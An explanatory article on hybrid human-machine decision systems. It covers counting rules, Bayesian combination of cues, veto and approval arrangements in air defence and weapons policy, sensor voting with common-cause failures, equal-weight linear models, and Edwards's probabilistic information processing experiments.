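# Hybrid decision systems: when to accept a computed result and when to have a person review it

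## Three ways to reach a decision, and what it means for a result to be final

A hybrid decision system is a procedure in which a computed result and human judgement both have a set part in reaching a decision. Someone must decide beforehand what the computer supplies, what the person supplies, and whose answer stands when the two differ. For example, a bank's software may score a loan application that an officer then grants or refuses, or a program may flag a mole in a photograph as a probable melanoma and leave the diagnosis to a dermatologist. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, uses the melanoma example throughout and defines such systems as ones in which human and machine agents "jointly contribute to the same task".

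Engineers used to divide work between people and machines by listing what each does well, giving calculation and storage to the machine and judgement to the person. *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985), a study for the US Army, argues that a fixed division suits few real tasks, because no two cases of a task demand quite the same knowledge, time and attention. It also argues that a computer model contains the assumptions of the specialists whose knowledge it uses, so in a complicated field nobody can guarantee that it covers every relevant factor. A person on the spot may have missing context, meaning relevant information about the case that the computer does not receive. But people are slower than computers, and a crowded screen can take up the attention they need to judge well. Whether to accept a computed result or have a person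 review it therefore depends on the task, and often on the case.

### The three procedures

Suppose the decision is whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and there are several pieces of evidence, called cues, such as the aircraft's speed and altitude.

A counting rule adds up the indicators that point to one conclusion, giving each equal or fixed points, and acts when the total reaches a set number. An example is "Treat the aircraft as hostile if at least three of the four indicators say so." The Patriot missile system of the mid-1980s used a similar but more elaborate rule at its highest level of automation. As Chinnis and colleagues describe the system, speed, altitude, passage over restricted areas and the reply to an electronic identification signal could each carry a weight, and the computer combined weights and scores to label the aircraft friendly, hostile or unknown. The total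 from such a rule is not a probability, so nobody can tell how often aircraft with a score of three are hostile until someone compares past totals with what the aircraft turned out to be.

Bayesian computation does produce a probability. It starts with a probability, such as the share of aircraft in the area that are hostile, and revises it by Bayes's theorem as each cue comes in. The strength of a cue is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the cue is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. If hostile pilots fly low twice as often as friendly ones, low altitude has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of "hostile", and observing it doubles the odds that the aircraft is hostile.

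In a hybrid system a person may then accept or reject the computed answer. Punzi and colleagues write this step as a function,

ρ(x, y, z) → accept or reject,

where x is the data on the case, y is the machine's prediction, and z is whatever expertise or information only the person has. If the person rejects y, the person's own answer replaces it. Much of the argument for including a person at all rests on z. Someone with nothing to add to x can still notice that the machine has broken down, but has little other ground for disagreeing with a sound calculation.

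In judgemental synthesis, a person weighs all the evidence and decides without a formula. Crews of the Hawk, an older American air defence missile, worked this way when they operated on their own. Under the standing criteria, an aircraft was an easy case if it gave no valid identification reply, flew outside the corridor reserved for friendly traffic and approached at high speed. If an equally fast aircraft gave no valid reply but was inside the corridor, the criteria conflicted, and according to Chinnis and colleagues the officer relied on subjective judgement and experience. The crew had radar and electronic equipment throughout, but no formula for combining the cues.

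### Gathering evidence and combining it

A computer can take on different parts of a decision. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separate four functions that designers can each automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For comparing the three procedures, the most useful distinction is between gathering the cues and combining them.

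A computer can gather information for a person to combine, as when a console displays altitude and radio frequency and the operator decides. A person can also gather information for a computer to combine, as when a nurse judges by eye how distressed a patient is and types in a number, which a program combines with the laboratory results. In the air defence systems of the 1980s, either people or the computer could do both jobs. A Hawk crew member threw a switch to challenge an aircraft for identification and the crew evaluated the reply, whereas a fully automatic Patriot did both automatically.

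Separating the gathering of cues from their combination matters when a decision goes wrong, because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. If a reviewer notices a valuable cue but gives it too little weight, the problem is in combining, and it may help to have the reviewer report the cue and let a formula weigh it. If a formula never receives the cue, the problem is in gathering, and better weighting of the other inputs won't fix it. Chinnis and colleagues could not tell whether their participants had failed to grasp how much one cue was worth or had grasped it but combined the cue badly. They asked for experiments on when a person should serve only as an extra "sensor" for the computer.

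### When a result becomes final

Here, a computed result is final if it leads to action without a person approving that case, even if someone can correct it later. Finality therefore doesn't depend on the program's confidence. A result can be final when only a bare majority of cues supports it, and a person may still have to approve one that the program rates 99% likely to be correct.

In the simplest arrangement, the computer acts alone. In the other two, it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time, or acts only after a person approves. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, places these three at the machine end of a five-step scale. At the human end, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack, or chooses from a list of targets that a program supplies.

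Veto and approval rules differ in what happens if the operator does nothing, though they can look alike on a screen because both show a proposed action and a button. If the operator is distracted, undecided or cut off by a failed radio link, the action stops under an approval rule but goes ahead under a veto rule. When an action goes ahead this way, the outcome doesn't show whether the operator studied the case or was looking elsewhere. This is why a result that takes effect because the time for a veto ran out still counts as final.

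Sharkey argues that a short veto window is unacceptable for weapons because an attack that proceeds by default undermines the presumptions in international humanitarian law that protect civilians. He also rejects having a person merely approve a target that a program has selected, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's result even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Sharkey was writing as chair of a group that campaigns for limits on such weapons. His point about defaults also applies to systems such as spam filters, though his legal conclusion does not.

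Designers can combine any of these arrangements with a way to reverse the result afterwards. A bank can unfreeze an account that its software froze by mistake, though the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. Nobody can undo a missile strike. Some actions fall between these two because a person can interrupt them partway. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who adapt Sharkey's scale, replace his veto level with one at which the program selects and engages targets under a supervisor who can override its choices and abort the attack. So the same number can refer on Sharkey's scale to the power to forbid an attack before it starts, and on theirs to the power to stop one already under way.

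In a review, a person examines a case before the result takes effect and can change the result. In an override, a person reverses a result the computer has already given, whether or not it has taken effect.

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are common shorthand for some of these arrangements, mostly in military writing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), under the US directive on autonomy in weapons, a human is "in the loop" when the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" when operators can monitor the weapon and halt an engagement. The human is "out of the loop" when the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets by itself, a definition that the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gives.

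This shorthand is inexact. The in-the-loop category includes "fire and forget" munitions, for which a person picks the target but may be unable to recall the weapon after launch. The definition also varies between documents. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reports that the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes in-the-loop systems as those in which a human "initiates actions", and contrasts them with future systems in which AI does so while people monitor. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. It is safer to state who starts the action, how long a person has to respond, what happens if nobody does, and whether anyone can undo the result.

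### False alarms, misses and calibration

A decision between two possibilities can go wrong in two ways. In a system that looks for hostile aircraft, a false alarm means treating a friendly aircraft as hostile, and a miss means treating a hostile aircraft as friendly. A single accuracy figure counts both errors equally. That matters little when they are about equally harmful, but they seldom are. Stopping an innocent bag at an airport scanner wastes a few minutes, while letting a bomb through may kill hundreds of people.

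Unequal costs change the probability at which it makes sense to act. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, with correct decisions costing nothing. Shooting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the aircraft is friendly. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × M. Shooting is the cheaper choice when

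p > F / (F + M).

If shooting down a friend and letting an enemy through are equally bad, the threshold is one half. It rises to 0.9 if shooting down a friend is nine times as bad, and falls to 0.1 if letting an enemy through is nine times as bad. Two commanders who agree on the evidence may therefore be right to act differently. A counting rule has no p to compare with the threshold, so its designer has to account for how bad each error is by choosing the total at which the rule acts. A higher total gives fewer false alarms and more misses.

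Even the best rule will sometimes lead to shooting the wrong aircraft, because no combination of imperfect cues identifies every aircraft correctly. Chinnis and colleagues distinguish the best decision given what was known from a good outcome in a particular case. A single failure or success is therefore only weak evidence of how good a procedure is, and error rates over many cases are a better guide.

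The threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities compared with it, so these need to be calibrated, meaning that results given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and an overconfident program reports a 0.95 probability that each aircraft in a group is hostile, when only 80% of them are. The program will have the battery fire on all of them, although at the true figure it should hold fire. People can also be badly calibrated when they say how sure they are.

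Besides being well calibrated, a useful decision procedure needs to separate the cases, by giving high probabilities to most hostile aircraft and low ones to most friendly aircraft. If half of all aircraft are hostile, a program that always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one aircraft from another. A program can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for particular kinds of cases. For example, it may be overconfident about low-flying aircraft and underconfident about high-flying ones, and the errors may cancel in the overall figures.

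### The five-cue air defence task

An experiment in the 1985 Army study is simple enough to work through exactly. Chinnis and colleagues recruited 24 people from schools and universities in northern Virginia and had each operate a simulated air defence console. Aircraft appeared at the top of a radar screen and all moved towards the operator at the same speed, taking about a minute to reach the line at which missiles fired. A second screen listed more information about each one. The operator had unlimited missiles and had to shoot down the hostile aircraft and spare the friendly ones.

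The simulation made each aircraft friendly or hostile with equal probability and then generated five cues.

| Cue | Suggests friendly | Suggests hostile | How often it is right | Available to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-passage corridor | Inside | Outside | 60% | Computer and person |
| Altitude | High | Low | 60% | Computer and person |
| Reply to identification signal | Friendly | Hostile | 60% | Computer and person |
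| Radio frequency | UHF | VHF | 60% | Computer and person |
| Side of the radar screen | Right | Left | 76% | Person only |

Among aircraft of the same true type, the cues were independent. For example, hostile aircraft flying low were no more likely than other hostile aircraft to be outside the corridor. Real cues are rarely independent in this way, and the researchers described the simulation as much simpler than any real system.

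The fifth cue is the context missing from this task. Participants were told that the enemy airbase lay beyond the top left of the screen and the friendly one beyond the top right, but they had to learn from practice how reliable an aircraft's position and the other cues were. Each session began with 250 training aircraft, and soon after each one crossed the firing line, the console showed whether the participant's decision had been right. Such prompt and complete feedback helps people learn, but a crew in combat could not count on it. Participants earned six cents for every aircraft they identified correctly, so a false alarm and a miss cost them the same.

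All the participants worked under three arrangements, in different orders and with both light and heavy traffic. In the manual arrangement, every aircraft began as "unknown", and the operator typed the numbers of those to shoot. In the override arrangement, the computer labelled every aircraft from its four cues, and each label stood unless the operator reversed it before the aircraft reached the firing line. In the screening arrangement, the computer decided only the clear cases, labelling an aircraft if at least three of its four cues agreed and marking the rest "unknown" for the operator to judge. The operator could still reverse the computer's labels. If he did nothing, unknown aircraft flew on unharmed, but the missile fired at any aircraft the computer had labelled hostile.

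## Counting rules: tallies, point scores and voting sensors

The designer of a counting rule chooses the indicators, decides which readings of each count as a yes, and sets the total at which to act. Applying the rule then only requires turning each reading into a yes or a no and counting the yeses. For example, at an air defence console, the designer must decide how low an aircraft has to fly to earn the point for low altitude. An aircraft just below that altitude scores the same as one flying much lower, so the rule discards some information. But anyone who has the readings can check the result by hand.

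A point score gives some indicators more points than others. The point values are a matter of judgement unless someone has fitted them to past cases. Patriot's officers could change the point values in their system during operations, though Chinnis and colleagues thought they would rarely do so.

### How the threshold trades misses against false alarms

In the air defence simulation, each of the computer's four cues points to the right answer 60% of the time, independently of the others. The number of cues pointing to "hostile" therefore follows the binomial distribution. For a hostile aircraft, the probability that exactly k of the four do so is

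C(4, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(4 − k),

where C(4, k) is the number of ways to pick k cues out of four. For a friendly aircraft, 0.6 and 0.4 change places.

| Cues pointing to "hostile" | Hostile aircraft with exactly this many | Friendly aircraft with exactly this many | Misses if the battery fires at this many or more | False alarms if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 13.0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 34.6% | 2.6% | 87.0% |
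| 2 | 34.6% | 34.6% | 17.9% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 15.4% | 52.5% | 17.9% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 2.6% | 87.0% | 2.6% |

Raising the threshold from two cues to three reduces false alarms from 52.5% to 17.9% of friendly aircraft, but increases misses by the same amount. No threshold makes both errors rare, because the cues are too weak.

If the two errors cost the same, the computer can do no better than follow the majority and toss a coin when the cues split two against two. It is then right whenever three or four cues point the right way, and half the time when two do:

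0.1296 + 0.3456 + ½ × 0.3456 = 0.648.

So the rule is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for a single cue. Three cues would do just as well as four, because a fourth can at most turn a two-to-one majority into a tie, and in a tie either answer is equally likely to be right.

Ties make up 34.6% of all aircraft. In a tie the four cues cancel out, so the chance that the aircraft is hostile is one half, the same as before the cues were considered. Firing on every tied aircraft, sparing every one and tossing a coin all give the same overall accuracy of 64.8%, and differ only in the kind of error they produce. Among the remaining aircraft, the majority is right 72.6% of the time. Because the computer could do no better than chance on ties, leaving them to the operator, as in the screening arrangement, gave up no advantage.

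When one kind of error is worse than the other, even a unanimous count may not be enough to act on. Of the aircraft for which all four cues point to "hostile", 83.5% are hostile. If shooting down a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy through, the battery needs 90% to fire, so it should hold fire whatever the total. The count still ranks the aircraft in the same order as Bayes's theorem would, because the cues are independent and equally strong.

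### Voting sensors

Industrial plants use counting rules to shut down equipment before it bursts, burns or leaks. An automatic safety function of this kind has sensors, a logic unit that reads them, and valves or switches that put the plant into a safe state. Since any sensor can fail, engineers often install several that measure the same thing and set the logic unit to act when enough of them detect danger. They call this voting, and write "two out of three" as 2oo3. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipeline with three pressure sensors. If at least two detect that the pressure has reached 48 bar, the logic unit closes two valves, either of which can stop the flow.

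Unlike the aircraft cues, these sensors all measure the same quantity. If one pressure sensor reads 50 bar and the other two read 30, a sensor is probably faulty, whereas an aircraft can fly low inside a safe-passage corridor without anything being broken.

The two errors have their own names in this field. A dangerous failure is a miss, in which the safety function doesn't act in an emergency. A spurious trip is a false alarm that shuts the plant down for nothing. Suppose that each sensor has a probability of 0.1 of failing to report a real emergency, and that the sensors fail independently. One-out-of-two voting fails only if both sensors do, with probability 0.1² = 0.01. Two-out-of-three voting fails if any two or all three do:

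3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Two-out-of-three voting is thus nearly three times as likely to miss an emergency as one-out-of-two, despite the extra sensor. But it causes fewer unneeded shutdowns. Under one-out-of-two voting, a false signal from either sensor stops the plant, so there are twice as many unneeded shutdowns as with a single sensor. Under two-out-of-three voting, false signals stop the plant only if a second sensor gives one while the first is still awaiting repair. Ye's formula for the yearly rate of these shutdowns, leaving out shared causes, is 6λ²T, where λ is the rate of false signals per sensor and T is the repair time in years. The factor is 6 because any of the three sensors can give the first false signal and either of the other two can give the second.

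The table assumes one false signal per sensor every ten years and repairs that take three days.

| Arrangement | Fails to act in an emergency | Unneeded shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | One in 10 years |
| One out of two | 1% | One in 5 years |
| Two out of two | 19% | One in about 6,000 years |
| Two out of three | 2.8% | One in about 2,000 years |

Unneeded shutdowns, or spurious trips, reduce production, and Ye argues that they also make a plant less safe. After many spurious trips, operators stop trusting the safety function and may bypass it, and each restart is another chance for someone to make a mistake. Ye complains that safety engineers nevertheless concentrate on dangerous failures, and that the main international standards contain no formula for spurious trips.

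### When the sensors share a cause of failure

A figure like "one in 2,000 years" is unreliable because it assumes that the sensors fail independently. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe two pressure sensors connected to the pipe through the same opening. If solids plug the opening, neither sensor can measure the pressure. Both sensors can also fail together if a technician calibrates them wrongly.

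The most widely used way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides each sensor's failures into two parts. A fraction β come from a shared cause, which the model assumes disables every sensor together, and the rest are independent. If p is the probability that a sensor fails and a = (1 − β)p is the independent part, the probability that two-out-of-three voting fails is approximately

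βp + 3a²(1 − a) + a³.

The table sets β at 0.1, so that one sensor failure in ten has a shared cause.

| Failure probability of one sensor | Two out of three, independent | Two out of three, β = 0.1 | Improvement over one sensor, independent | Improvement, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 3.6 times | 3 times |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 34 times | 8 times |
| 0.001 | 0.000003 | 0.0001 | 334 times | 10 times |

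Voting keeps most of its benefit with the poor sensors of the earlier example, because two independent failures at once are more common than shared failures. It loses most of that benefit with good sensors, where an engineer who assumed independence would expect three failures per million emergencies and get about a hundred. Adding sensors can't bring the probability of failure below βp, so with β at 0.1, voting can never be more than ten times as reliable as one sensor.

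The shared cause also changes how the voting arrangements compare. At p = 0.001, one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting both fail about once in 10,000 emergencies, so the third sensor avoids unneeded shutdowns with almost no loss of safety. This conclusion assumes that a shared cause always disables every sensor. Rausand and Lundteigen also describe a refined model by Per Hokstad in which a shared cause may disable only two of three sensors. With that model's standard values, the shared-cause term for two-out-of-three voting is twice that for one-out-of-two.

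Engineers often estimate β from a checklist. The one in the international standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions, such as how far apart the sensors are and who maintains them, and gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores. Field data suggest that the results are also too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed values of 11% to 20%, all above the checklist's maximum. For pressure, level, temperature and flow transmitters, they proposed 15%, compared with 6% in an earlier handbook. At p = 0.001, this change raises the predicted failure probability of two-out-of-three voting from 0.00006 to 0.00015. The installations varied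 widely, and some had no shared failures for certain equipment, so an average β may fit a particular plant badly.

To reduce β, engineers make the sensors less alike. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends using different technologies, independent power and other utilities, separate maintenance and testing, and physical distance between sensors. However, a plant with three kinds of sensor is harder to maintain, and its technicians have more ways to make mistakes.

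### Why equal points often predict well

A count gives every indicator the same weight, although some surely predict better than others. Statisticians can instead fit the weights to past cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared the two approaches using linear models, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors. The table gives the paper's correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

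| Outcome | Cases and predictors | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on the cases used for fitting | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| First-year grades, University of Illinois | 90 students, 10 measures | .60 | .69 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings, University of Oregon | 111 students, 3 measures | .48 | .54 | .38 |

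Fitted weights always win on the cases used for fitting, because that is what fitting means. Some of the advantage comes from accidents of the sample, however, and these don't recur in new cases. Equal weights did better on new cases in both groups of students and clearly worse with the psychiatric patients. (Dawes lists the Illinois students twice, since two groups of judges had assessed them, but it is one result.)

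The amount of data explains much of this pattern. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they do better, citing computer simulations by Schmidt in 1971 and Claudy in 1972, among others. The psychiatric study had 78 patients per predictor, and the Illinois study had only nine students per predictor. The Oregon study had 37, but the researchers fitted the weights on half the students, or about 18 per predictor, which is within Dawes's range.

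Equal weights come so close because moderate changes in the weights barely change the predictions. If two predictors X and Y are uncorrelated and measured on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at .80, and the plain sum X + Y correlates with either at .95. Wilks pointed out in 1938 that different weighted sums of the same predictors tend to agree. In 1974 Dawes and Corrigan went further and drew weights at random, fixing only whether each predictor counted for or against the outcome. Over 10,000 draws for each data set, the predictions' average correlation with the outcome was .30 for the psychiatric patients, .51 for the Illinois students and .39 for the Oregon students.

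Choosing the predictors matters more than weighting them, and it helps if they don't overlap. If there are M standardised predictors, the correlation of their equally weighted sum with the outcome is

(sum of their separate correlations with the outcome) / √(M + M(M − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation among the predictors. Four unrelated predictors that each correlate .30 with the outcome together reach .60. If they correlate .50 with one another, they reach only .38, because each largely repeats what the others have already contributed.

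Equal weighting requires predictors on a common scale, because adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 all but ignores the grades. The designer must also know whether a higher value of each predictor should raise or lower the prediction, and that direction must hold throughout the predictor's range and whatever the values of the other predictors. Body temperature fails this condition because both high and low readings are bad signs, so it has to be recoded as distance from normal. When predictors correlate negatively with each other, different weightings can no longer be relied on to give similar results.

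Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes Daniel Kahneman's later summary that an equally weighted formula is "likely to be just as accurate in predicting new cases" as the fitted one. The psychiatric result shows that this claim is too strong where data are plentiful. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) describes a compromise, a fitting method that penalizes unequal weights so that they differ only as far as the data justify.

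Equal weights are also useful when there is no outcome to fit. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and the city's policymakers could not agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against injury and danger to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each criterion, then weighted the criteria equally. The city council accepted the bullet they found, which had more stopping power than the existing one and less risk of injury. Dawes adds that every bullet but eight was worse than some rival on both stopping power and harm, so any weighting would have picked one of those eight. Separating the experts' ratings from the political choice may have helped more than the particular weights.

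### When a count can be final

A plant can let its voting sensors act without a person's approval because the rule is easy to inspect. Three yes-or-no sensors have eight possible combinations, and a technician can test them all. The response is also set in advance, even for equipment failures. Ye notes that some safety functions shut the plant down when they detect a dangerous fault in themselves. The remaining uncertainty is mainly about how reliable the sensors are and how independently they fail, and engineers can measure both.

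A plain count is less suitable when some cues are much more accurate than others. In the air defence simulation, one cue, the side of the screen an aircraft is on, is right 76% of the time. Adding it to the computer's four cues, with one point each, would give a majority that is right 73.8% of the time, which is worse than using that cue alone. Giving it three points and the others one each raises the figure to 77.2%. In a similar case from banking, Dawes reports that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone correctly sorted 48 of 60 firms (80%) into those that would go bankrupt and those that would not. Fitted linear models using several ratios were right about 78% of the time.

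The harm from dependent cues is harder to notice. Suppose two of the computer's four cues always agreed with each other, for example because both came from the same faulty radar track. Accuracy would fall only from 64.8% to 62.4%, but the designer would overestimate the chance that the aircraft is hostile. With a unanimous count, that chance would be 77% instead of the expected 83.5%, and with a count of three it would be 60% instead of 69%.

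Exceptions are harder to fix than either of these. A friendly pilot with a damaged aircraft may return low, outside the corridor and with a dead transponder, and so collect three hostile points from the damage alone. A designer can add an indicator for radio distress calls, then another for the next exception, but after enough additions nobody can check the rule by hand. If such cases are common enough to matter and a mistake can't be undone, the count should go to someone who has time to find out what happened to the aircraft before the battery fires.

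## Bayesian computation from human and machine estimates

Bayesian computation takes the weight of each cue from how often the cue occurs, instead of leaving a designer to choose the points. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. If an aircraft is three times as likely to be hostile as friendly, the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability is 75%. For these two hypotheses, Bayes's theorem is

P(hostile | cue) / P(friendly | cue) = [P(cue | hostile) / P(cue | friendly)] × [P(hostile) / P(friendly)],

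where the upright bar means "given". The last fraction is the prior odds, which hold before anyone has seen the cue. The middle fraction is the cue's likelihood ratio, and the result is the posterior odds. In words, posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

Suppose 100 hostile and 100 friendly aircraft approach, and 60 of the hostile ones and 40 of the friendly ones fly low. The odds that a low-flying aircraft is hostile are 60 to 40, or 1.5. This equals the prior odds of 1 multiplied by the likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4.

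When a second cue comes in, the posterior odds from the first become the new prior odds. The computer therefore only has to multiply the ratios together, in any order, as long as the cues are independent among aircraft of the same true type.

### The five-cue task in odds

In the air defence simulation, each of the computer's four cues has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 when it points to "hostile", and the inverse when it points to "friendly". The fifth cue, the side of the screen, has a ratio of 0.76/0.24, or about 3.17. Half the aircraft are hostile, so the prior odds are 1. If k of the computer's four cues point to "hostile", the odds from those four are

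1.5^k / 1.5^(4 − k) = 1.5^(2k − 4).

When all the ratios are equal, the result depends only on the number of cues counted, k, and not on which cues they are. Bayesian computation then reduces to counting the cues and converting the total into a probability.

| Computer's cues pointing to "hostile" | Chance of hostile from these four | If the aircraft is also on the left | If it is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
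| 0 | 16.5% | 38.5% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 30.8% | 58.5% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 24% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 87.7% | 41.5% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 94.1% | 61.5% |

The best answer follows the side of the screen unless all four of the other cues contradict it. This rule is right when the side is right and the other four are not all wrong, or when the side is wrong and the other four are all right:

0.76 × (1 − 0.4⁴) + 0.24 × 0.6⁴ = 0.772.

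No way of combining these five cues can be right more than 77.2% of the time. The count that gave three points to the side of the screen reached the same figure because three is close to the correct weight. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying ratios becomes adding points, the side of the screen is worth log 3.17 / log 1.5, or about 2.8 times as much as each of the other cues. Adding the computer's four cues raises accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points over using the side of the screen alone.

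If the battery fires only when the probability that an aircraft is hostile is at least 90%, as in the earlier example where one error is worse than the other, the computer's four cues alone never justify firing, but all five cues do when they agree. Using all five, the battery would shoot down 9.8% of hostile aircraft and 0.6% of friendly ones.

### Edwards's division of labour

In this task the person sees the strongest cue, which the computer lacks, but only the computer can be relied on to multiply correctly. In the early 1960s Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, proposed a system for this situation, which he called probabilistic information processing (PIP). Experts judge the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, and a computer combines the ratios by Bayes's theorem.

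*Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966), a report to the US Air Force, divided a decision into 13 steps and assigned each to people, machines or both.

| Step | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognise that there is a decision to make | People | Beforehand |
| 2. List the possible actions | People | Beforehand |
| 3. List the states of the world that affect the outcome | People | Beforehand |
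| 4. Decide which kinds of value are at stake | People | Beforehand |
| 5. Judge each outcome on each kind of value | People | Beforehand |
| 6. Combine these values into one payoff per outcome | Machines | Beforehand |
| 7. Choose the sources of information | People | Beforehand |
| 8. Collect the data | Both | During the case |
| 9. Filter, format and display the data | Both | During the case |
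| 10. Judge the likelihood ratio of each item | People | During the case |
| 11. Combine the ratios into posterior probabilities | Machines | During the case |
| 12. Choose the action with the best expected value | Machines | During the case |
| 13. Carry out the decision | Both | During the case |

The experiments concern steps 10 and 11. Edwards separated these steps because people had proved bad at combining evidence even when they understood each item. In a 1966 experiment, he and Lawrence Phillips drew poker chips from a bag and asked people how probable it was that the bag held mostly blue chips. If the two kinds of bag are 60% and 40% blue, each chip has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as one of the computer's aircraft cues. A lead of 25 blue chips then gives odds of about 25,000 to 1. With leads that large, people still put the probability at 80% to 90%. Edwards called this failure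 to revise far enough "conservatism".

He asked experts for ratios because six of the experimenters had first tried the simpler question of how probable each item was under each hypothesis, and irrelevant detail had dominated their answers. For example, a report that a diplomatic cake was decorated with candied flowers is more probable than one that specifies candied edelweiss, regardless of which hypothesis about a government's plans is true. Such detail cancels out when experts judge the ratio of an item's probabilities under two hypotheses.

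With five hypotheses and 100 items of data, the method requires experts to judge 400 ratios. Edwards let a commander veto the computed answer, but hoped the veto would seldom be used.

He was unsure whether the experts should see the running total. In a follow-up with 11 students, those who could see it moved the log odds only about two-thirds as far as those who couldn't. The students who saw the total had apparently begun adjusting their ratios to produce the total they thought was right, and so were combining the evidence in their heads again. A designer who wants independent estimates therefore has to hide the total from the people who supply them.

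### Simulated bombs and simulated wars

The System Development Corporation, a military software company, ran the first test of a PIP system. Kaplan and Newman (1963), in *A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)*, gave 18 students simulated reports of nuclear detonations across a map of 40 squares. The enemy followed one of three strategies, aiming every bomb at military, industrial or civilian targets, and the bombs often missed. Each student worked under two conditions. In one, the student stated the probability of each strategy directly. In the other, the student assumed each strategy in turn was true and judged how likely a bomb was to land where it did, and a computer combined the answers.

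Both methods favoured the correct strategy, but PIP became more certain of it, and faster, in all but one of nine comparisons. But the reports were very easy to interpret. The early ones had likelihood ratios of 60 to 1 or more, so a perfect calculation usually reached its maximum after two bombs. The scoring also worked against the direct estimates. The students' three probabilities did not have to add up to one, and the experimenters rescaled them afterwards. If a student wrote 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, rescaling reduced the 0.7 to 0.58. Kaplan and Newman acknowledged that this explained part of the difference. Edwards reports that when the same group made the task more complicated later that year, PIP did slightly worse than direct judgement.

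Edwards's own experiment was much larger. He trained 34 students in the politics of an imaginary 1975 in which any of several wars might be about to break out. Each student then worked through 18 scenarios of 60 items each, made up of radar readings, intelligence reports and descriptions of satellite photographs. After every item, the student compared each of five war hypotheses with peace. One group estimated likelihood ratios, which the computer combined. The other groups combined the evidence themselves and gave the result as odds, as probabilities, or as a fair price for insurance against the war. The insurance group was meant to represent existing practice, in which a commander looks at the data and decides what to do.

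Edwards fitted a line relating the PIP group's final odds to those of each other group.

| PIP | Group revising odds | Group stating probabilities | Group pricing insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 for war | 4.0 to 1 for | 4.6 to 1 for | 1.9 to 1 for |
| 19 to 1 for war | 2.0 to 1 for | 2.4 to 1 for | 1.2 to 1 for |
| Even | 1.7 to 1 against | 1.3 to 1 against | 1.9 to 1 against |
| 99 to 1 against war | 11.9 to 1 against | 7.7 to 1 against | 6.6 to 1 against |

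The main comparison in the published version, *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968), is between odds of 99 to 1 from PIP and 4.5 to 1 from the next best system. But the scales on the 1966 graphs only go up to 10 to 1 in favour of war, so this comparison seems to extend the fitted line beyond the results. The comparisons for odds against war don't have this problem, and they also show a large gap.

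The groups mostly agreed on which hypothesis the evidence favored, with correlations of at least 0.85 between PIP and each of the others, but they differed on how strongly the evidence favored it. That could change a decision, since odds of 99 to 1 are a probability of 99% and odds of 4.6 to 1 are only 82%. If the threshold for acting were 90%, PIP would lead to action and the other systems would not.

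### Why extreme odds do not prove accuracy

The experiment shows that PIP produced more certain estimates from the items, but not that the items justified odds of 99 to 1. The scenarios did not come from a process that anyone could use to calculate the correct odds. The writers had a war in mind when they assembled the items, but the link between an item and the war was only their opinion. As Edwards put it, in the absence of an objective criterion it was "impossible to tell which group is most nearly unbiased".

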